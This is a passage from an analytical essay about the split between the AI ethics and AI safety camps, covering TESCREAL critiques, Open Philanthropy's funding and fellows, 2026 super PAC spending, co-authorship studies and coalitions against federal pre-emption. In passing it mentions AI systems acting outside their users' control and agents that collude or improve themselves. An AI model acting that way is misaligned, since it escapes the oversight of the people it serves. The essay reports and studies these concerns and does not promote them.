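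Brennan accepts that the seven movements share some premises. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he thinks we would otherwise build something that kills us all. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would lead to the deaths of people AI could have saved. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI is one of the most important technologies, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, since an effective altruist can easily fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

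Torres also warns that longtermists could justify harming people alive now for the sake of trillions who might live later. Brennan replies that philosophers of every school argue about repugnant thought experiments, and that longtermists seldom act on theirs. Big effective altruist funders spread their grants between people alive today and future generations. Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres is factual. Whether it makes sense to worry about AI more than about climate change depends on whether AI might drive us extinct within thirty years.

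Maréchal's own evidence suggests that money explains the executives' politics better than these beliefs do. She cites Andreessen, who says he abandoned the Democrats because of dissent among tech workers, a crackdown on cryptocurrencies and Biden's efforts to regulate AI, none of which has much to do with posthuman minds. If TESCREAL beliefs pushed people towards Trump, it is also hard to explain why Amodei is an exception, since he runs the lab with the closest ties to effective altruism.

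### The money

Gebru's complaint about money is mainly about who doesn't get it. She told Navaroli that Rudy Fraser was using his savings to fund his work on BlackSky, a social media project, while Altman can build something bad, fail, and still have billions. Maréchal claims that effective altruists are flooding tech policy with cash, which is easier to check than Gebru's complaint.

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy. This grant-maker gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported these grants, among others:

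| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank | $55 million, then $42 million | 2019 and 2021 |
| First Horizon fellows in government and think tanks | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety, publisher of the extinction statement | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| RAND, a think tank | $5.5 million for AI, $10 million for biosecurity | spring 2023 |

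The same month, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, put Open Philanthropy's total spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million. She described new policy groups, most of them with links to effective altruism. One, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, got its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank to which Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million for work on AI governance. Another, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had no such backing, and its co-founder said he was paying for it himself.

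Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, and its AI budget has since grown sharply. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. These categories don't include policy by name, so the totals don't show how much money reaches Washington, but individual grants have grown. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records that in 2025 the institute, which Matsakis had described as a newcomer, received $11.5 million over two years.

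Maréchal is therefore right that there is a great deal of money, but "dedicated to the AI utopia" describes its purpose poorly. The phrase has some basis, since Open Philanthropy told its newsletter readers that it funded work to harness AI's benefits as well as to reduce its risks. But the billion dollars is for safety and security. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversees the funder's AI policy grants, has written that if anyone builds superintelligence under conditions like today's, probably everyone will die or lose nearly all their power. He added that he is less certain once he takes other people's views into account.

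Muehlhauser has also tried to correct what he considers misconceptions about the funder. Posting as lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that it turns down most proposals for many different reasons, and that neither it nor Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, can do everything. When readers pressed him on whether Good Ventures avoided groups on the political right, he conceded that it had decided not to fund some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but said his team regularly sent such proposals to other donors. He also posted examples of staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies, which counts against the idea that the funder is an arm of the industry.

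The exchange raised a problem that Maréchal doesn't mention, which is the field's heavy reliance on one couple's fortune. One reader estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, though Muehlhauser disputed the figure. Such reliance makes the field vulnerable to the couple's preferences, even if the couple is generous and sincere.

### The access

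The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, which US law allows. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the institute in 2022. By October 2023 Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that develop advanced AI.

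Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because fellows could help write laws in which their funder had a stake. Open Philanthropy's links with the labs made the problem look worse. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would help bring in a licensing system that only the biggest companies could cope with.

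Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had criticised the pause letter in Hendrix's report, complained that effective altruism's influence was "all kind of hidden". He had some grounds for this. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, which has funded Tech Policy Press. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman explained that the document wasn't final.

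Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the institute doesn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued "ideological diversity". Zwetsloot also said government needs its own technical experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich labs and give smaller developers an advantage. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

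Horizon has kept growing. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023 and that it has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. One of the Republicans, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office didn't answer the newspaper's question about whether its fellow helped shape the bill. This is thin evidence of influence, because national security hawks also want to limit chip exports. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism.

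But the objection to access, the hardest of the three complaints to answer, doesn't depend on evidence that a fellow rewrote a bill. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". That would be a fair request even if every warning about AI were correct, and it should apply just as strictly to fellows with corporate sponsors.

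### The 2026 elections

Defenders of this funding often reply that the AI industry spends far more to prevent regulation than effective altruists spend to promote it. That wasn't true of spending on candidates in the 2026 congressional elections.

Most of the money came from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the biggest network favoring light regulation, wants a single national law that overrides state ones. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, names Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz as donors of $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife as other major donors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the network planned to spend $125 million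 that year.

Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. When Anthropic (2026) announced a first gift of $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, it warned of people misusing AI and of AI systems acting outside their users' control. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the network from spending the company's money on elections, but Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own.

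Maréchal had written in May that news outlets were describing a proxy war, though the phrase "TESCREAL camps" was her own. Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, for example, had described a rift over regulation between Anthropic and a group backed by OpenAI's president. But she was right that the two sides would fight hard. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Stan, whose count was slightly higher, reported that Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

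After the general election, Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $27.9 million in spending on candidates by super PACs opposed to strict regulation, and $44.4 million by those in favour of it. The second figure isn't all effective altruist money. It includes spending by groups with support from teachers' unions, tech workers and Democratic donors, whose main concern is who controls AI. But some donors do fit Maréchal's description. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, interviewed Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, who said he had started giving because he feared that Leading the Future would frighten candidates into silence.

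Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and leading figures in the industry gave more than $180 million to political groups. This larger figure doesn't show that industry outspends its critics, because it includes money from Anthropic, a company asking for regulation. Industry may still outspend its critics on lobbying, which continues after elections and doesn't appear in any of these election figures.

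The effect of this spending is also unclear. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists for it. The Democrats Public First backed won and most of its Republicans lost, but Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year and might have won many of those races anyway.

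### Do accelerationists and effective altruists belong together?

The TESCREAL label obscures more about policy views than it explains. Andreessen and Amodei both expect AI to transform the world, but they funded opposite sides of the fight over regulation. Effective accelerationism, which Maréchal describes as explicitly committed to deregulation, isn't one of the acronym's seven parts. Torres, who helped coin "TESCREAL", supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, according to Brennan. On that question, the biggest in AI policy, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

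The Trump administration made the division clearer in September 2026, four months after Maréchal's essay. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that one of its under-secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous". This doesn't contradict Maréchal, who had said that the two camps were rivals. But her readers could easily conclude that effective altruists were a faction within Trump's coalition, when his officials were about to denounce them publicly.

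The label is more useful for explaining how the leading labs came about. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, Moskovitz helped finance Anthropic, and many effective altruists went to work at the top AI companies because they believed AI could do enormous good or enormous harm. A critic who thinks nobody should be trying to build AGI can reasonably hold effective altruists responsible for that effort, along with the accelerationists. But a senator deciding how to vote on binding rules for the biggest labs would learn very little from the label, because Andreessen and Amodei would give her opposite advice.

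## Should the two camps work together?

Maréchal closes her essay by asking everyone in tech policy, "which side are you on?" She puts the MAGA movement, Elon Musk and Sam Altman on one side, and democracy, human rights and the rule of law on the other. She doesn't say where effective altruists belong, but she describes them as one of two rival camps that share an ideology. She also calls judging policy proposals apart from their political context "appeasement at best", so she would probably refuse to ally with effective altruists, even over a bill she liked.

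Maréchal said nearly as much on the day the essay appeared. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) asked her about a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders had just hosted. She thought Sanders and many others in Washington had fallen for the fallacy that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Effective altruists are fighting the tech right, so progressives mistake them for allies, and the movement's money makes the mistake more tempting.

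She also objected to how the panel assigned responsibility. She said that people discussing nuclear weapons understand that humans decide how many to build and whether to use them. Talk of superintelligence, she argued, assigns those decisions to an imaginary machine and excuses the people who build and profit from it. The clips they played only partly support her. Sanders had complained that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building a runaway train, and Bender admitted that one panellist, the AI researcher David Krueger, sounded as if he were holding the companies to account.

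Maréchal called the superintelligence scenario "made up", and Bender thinks it will never happen. Anyone who agrees with them has little reason to join a campaign against superintelligence. But the hosts were too quick to dismiss some of the evidence. When Krueger said that the leading companies used AI to write almost all their code and were trying to automate their research, Hanna called it "bullshit". Five months later, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, though it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

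Tech Policy Press has also published the opposite view. For *Reflections at the Edge of Democracy and Tech*, Jahangir, Jackson and Hendrix (2025) interviewed twelve experts. One was Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, where Maréchal once worked. Givens said advocates have to deal with the harms that are happening now. But she thought the remedies, such as transparency, testing and accountability, are also "the building blocks for dealing with long-term harms", so the two "can't be pitted against each other".

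Givens makes the best case for cooperation in these pieces because the argument doesn't require anyone to change their mind about extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want independent testing of hiring software, and the same testers could later examine stronger models. But the argument only works where one rule serves both camps' purposes, and Givens named kinds of rules rather than a particular law.

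### Four ways to handle the dispute

"Working together" could mean sharing a conference room or agreeing on moral philosophy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways of dealing with the tensions between the camps. They had researchers in mind, so the Tech Policy Press pieces fit only roughly:

- Radical confrontation: people mainly try to discredit the other side. Maréchal's essay comes closest. Brian Chen's essay against the word "safety" is much milder.
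- Disengagement: people avoid the disagreement, often by keeping to technical matters. Alvarado (2024), in *A Look at California’s Sweeping AI Safety Bill*, comes near this. His report on SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom later vetoed, presents it as an answer to worries about ethics and bias too, but quotes nobody from the AI ethics camp.
- Compartmentalised coexistence: people share a venue and state their priorities without testing them against each other. The Senate forum on doomsday scenarios began this way, as guests took turns to give their odds.
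- Critical bridging: people set out where they disagree and look for work they can do together, such as designing a test or a standard. Givens's remark points this way, though she didn't propose a joint project.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging. They note that it could connect communities, worldviews or research problems, but they make a case only for connecting problems. To find shared problems, they collected 3,550 papers: 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 on AI safety from an earlier dataset and the websites of labs and researchers. One of the pair then read each paper's title and abstract and assigned the paper up to three categories of risk.

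They highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- systems that nobody can explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- undisclosed training data
- failures when conditions change
- malicious use

Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study algorithmic management at work and automated decisions that people cannot appeal, while safety researchers study AI agents that collude or improve themselves.

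The two fields overlap, but their goals sometimes differ. Ethics papers on explanation are often about whether a person can act on the reason a system gives for its decision. Safety papers are more often about seeing inside a model to monitor and control it. A tool that finds a hidden goal in a model may be useless to someone who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields' abstracts have grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They caution that this may be partly because AI writing tools make prose more uniform.

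### How separate are the researchers?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same camp. Random pairing would give about 50% for groups of these sizes.

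That result, the best-known number from the study, hides a large group of authors who are the most likely to connect the camps. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were "mixed", meaning that their work matched keywords from both fields. The separate percentages for safety and ethics add up to exactly 83.1% if the calculation had only two groups, which suggests that it left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

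Roytburg and Miller's abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. In their results, the figure refers to authors, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect much of this research regardless of camp, so the 88.1% is weak evidence of a fragile link between hostile groups.

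Another of their measures is better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. The camps are further apart than chance would predict, though not nearly as far as the abstract suggests.

Co-authorship data shows which researchers publish together, but not whether they read one another's work or whether distrust, training or separate funding keeps them apart. It also leaves out lobbying, so a civil rights lawyer and a safety campaigner could spend a year fighting the same bill without appearing in the data.

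### Two arguments for an alliance

One argument for working together is that the division into two camps is false. Many people worry about both discrimination and loss of control, as the large group of mixed authors suggests, and some dangers, such as a few companies gaining enormous power, concern both camps. If people treat concern about one risk as a sign of which camp someone belongs to, they will distrust good proposals because of who made them.

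The argument is right about individuals, who can care about as many risks as they like. It is less helpful for organisations, because a group with two lobbyists still has to decide which bill they work on.

The other argument is that both camps face the same opponent. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 essay by a self-described member of the safety community, argues that the camps are quarrelling while technology companies try to prevent any regulation. Meta had thirty lobbyists working on AI, and two-thirds of European lawmakers' meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations. Both camps supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order. Arnold and Toner (2024) similarly argue in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* that the feud holds back AI governance and that the camps should pursue their shared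 policy goals.

The Transformer essay also suggests that companies may be encouraging the feud. It cites Nick Clegg, then at Meta, who urged people to focus on current problems rather than "speculative future risks". Alvarado reports a similar case, in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that SB 1047 rested on an "illusion" of existential risk spread by "delusional think-tanks". These cases show that a company can use one camp's arguments to resist the other's bills, but they don't prove a plan to divide the critics, since either man may have believed what he said.

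### Why critics refuse

Some critics think the safety camp has misunderstood the cause of the problem. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) describe AI as a project through which funders and developers sustain their networks of wealth and power. They argue that "decoys" draw scholars, critics and policymakers into helping build the world the industry wants. If they are right, a campaign for safer models could succeed completely and still leave the same few companies in charge.

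But this disagreement doesn't match the division between the camps. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats concentrated power as the source of nearly all the harms from AI, including the catastrophic ones. It calls for a broad coalition of people who disagree about the details. An effective altruist who believes this agrees more with Vertesi and colleagues than with a fellow effective altruist who only wants better tests.

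Distrust of funders is harder to overcome. Stanford Critical AI's *Stanford, are you awake?* lists effective altruist groups alongside AI labs and big technology companies as sources of money that "shape policy agendas" and direct attention to speculative risks. Bracy writes in *The Critics are Right* that progressive groups have less money than the right or AI safety groups, who "seem to save their harshest critiques for us". In a coalition, the partner who pays for the staff and polling usually has the most say over which compromises to accept. Transformer's case for unity has the same problem because its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, as it disclosed in a later article.

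The remedies can conflict too. Allowing only a few closely supervised developers might slow a dangerous race but would also concentrate power. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets outsiders study it but also lets criminals remove its safeguards. The camps' differences matter at least for rules about who may build the most powerful systems, although *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that they don't seem to matter for policy recommendations.

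### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories as different as Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

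But the breadth was mainly political. The statement contained no demands on discrimination, surveillance or labour. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, co-founder Anthony Aguirre said many people want powerful AI tools for science, medicine and productivity. Hanna objected to a similar remark on the podcast by Max Tegmark, another co-founder. She thought anyone content with AI's other uses was ignoring the industry's growing power and its role in weakening democracy.

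When Tegmark told Sanders's panel about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", Hanna's response was "endless screaming". Maréchal puts MAGA on the wrong side of the contest she thinks matters most. Her test would exclude Bannon whatever he thought about AI, and an alliance that includes him could hardly pass it.

Some people inside the safety camp also had doubts. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* objected that organisers shouldn't write a statement and then ask researchers to sign it, because researchers tend to want wording that matches their beliefs exactly.

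Tegmark helped coordinate a wider declaration in March 2026. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that labour unions, progressives, faith groups and Bannon supported it, and that its 34 principles covered concentrated power and corporate accountability as well as human control. The declaration was much closer to the AI ethics agenda, but for people like Maréchal, supporting it still meant joining a coalition with Bannon.

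### The fight over state AI laws

The campaign against federal pre-emption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, is a better test of cooperation because both camps had something to lose. Civil rights groups wanted to protect state rules on discrimination and facial recognition, while safety advocates wanted rules for the most advanced models, which they soon won in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws require developers to publish plans for managing risks and to report safety incidents to the state (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

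The camps mostly campaigned in parallel against the ten-year ban that House Republicans proposed in May 2025. Common Sense Media (2025) and three other organisations led a letter from 77 groups. One of the three was Encode, a youth-led organisation that had backed SB 1047. In June, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights sent senators a separate letter. According to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025), more than 50 organisations, including the NAACP, signed it and warned that the ban would end state efforts against algorithmic discrimination.

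Congress dropped the ban. When its supporters tried to attach a similar one to a defence bill that autumn, Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced a letter from more than 250 organisations, and Congress declined again. In December, President Trump issued an executive order meant to block state laws.

In 2026 the camps began to sign the same documents. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) contains a letter on discrimination, privacy and job security at work. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both work on AI safety, signed it alongside unions, Givens's centre, the Leadership Conference and Data & Society, where Chen directs policy. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. The letter doesn't mention extinction, so the safety groups were supporting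 an agenda that came mainly from labour and civil rights groups.

DAIR, Hanna's institute, is not among the signatories. It had joined Data & Society and Givens's centre in the People's AI Action Plan, a joint statement on the AI Now Institute's website. DAIR may have objected to the other signatories or to the text, or nobody may have asked it to sign.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then drafted the Great American AI Act, which gave the safety groups a reason to leave the coalition. The policy writer Anton Leicht explains in *The Flood* that the bill would have created a federal version of the strongest state laws on advanced AI and given more money to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Safety groups could have taken the deal and left their partners to defend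 whatever state laws survived.

Instead, prominent safety groups rejected it forcefully. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* describes how the group worked with Encode, Public Citizen and Demand Progress to gather thousands of petitions in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against pre-emption, and held a press conference with union and civil rights leaders. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* announced another joint letter, whose signatories included the Service Employees International Union and Common Cause.

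This is good evidence against the suspicion that safety groups would abandon their allies as soon as someone offered them rules for advanced models. It doesn't prove loyalty, since they also had their own state laws to protect and may have expected a better offer later.

Leicht's account also shows what the safety camp lost through the alliance. He thought the bill's safety gains "would unmistakably be real". His earlier essay, *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, argued that it was easy to unite people against broad pre-emption that offered them nothing in return, but that this didn't make laws on advanced AI more likely. Groups that can defeat a bill together may still be unable to agree on one they support. The safety groups have already signed a letter about workers' rights, and they will have more reason to keep turning down such deals if unions and civil rights groups also lobby for rules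 on the most advanced models.
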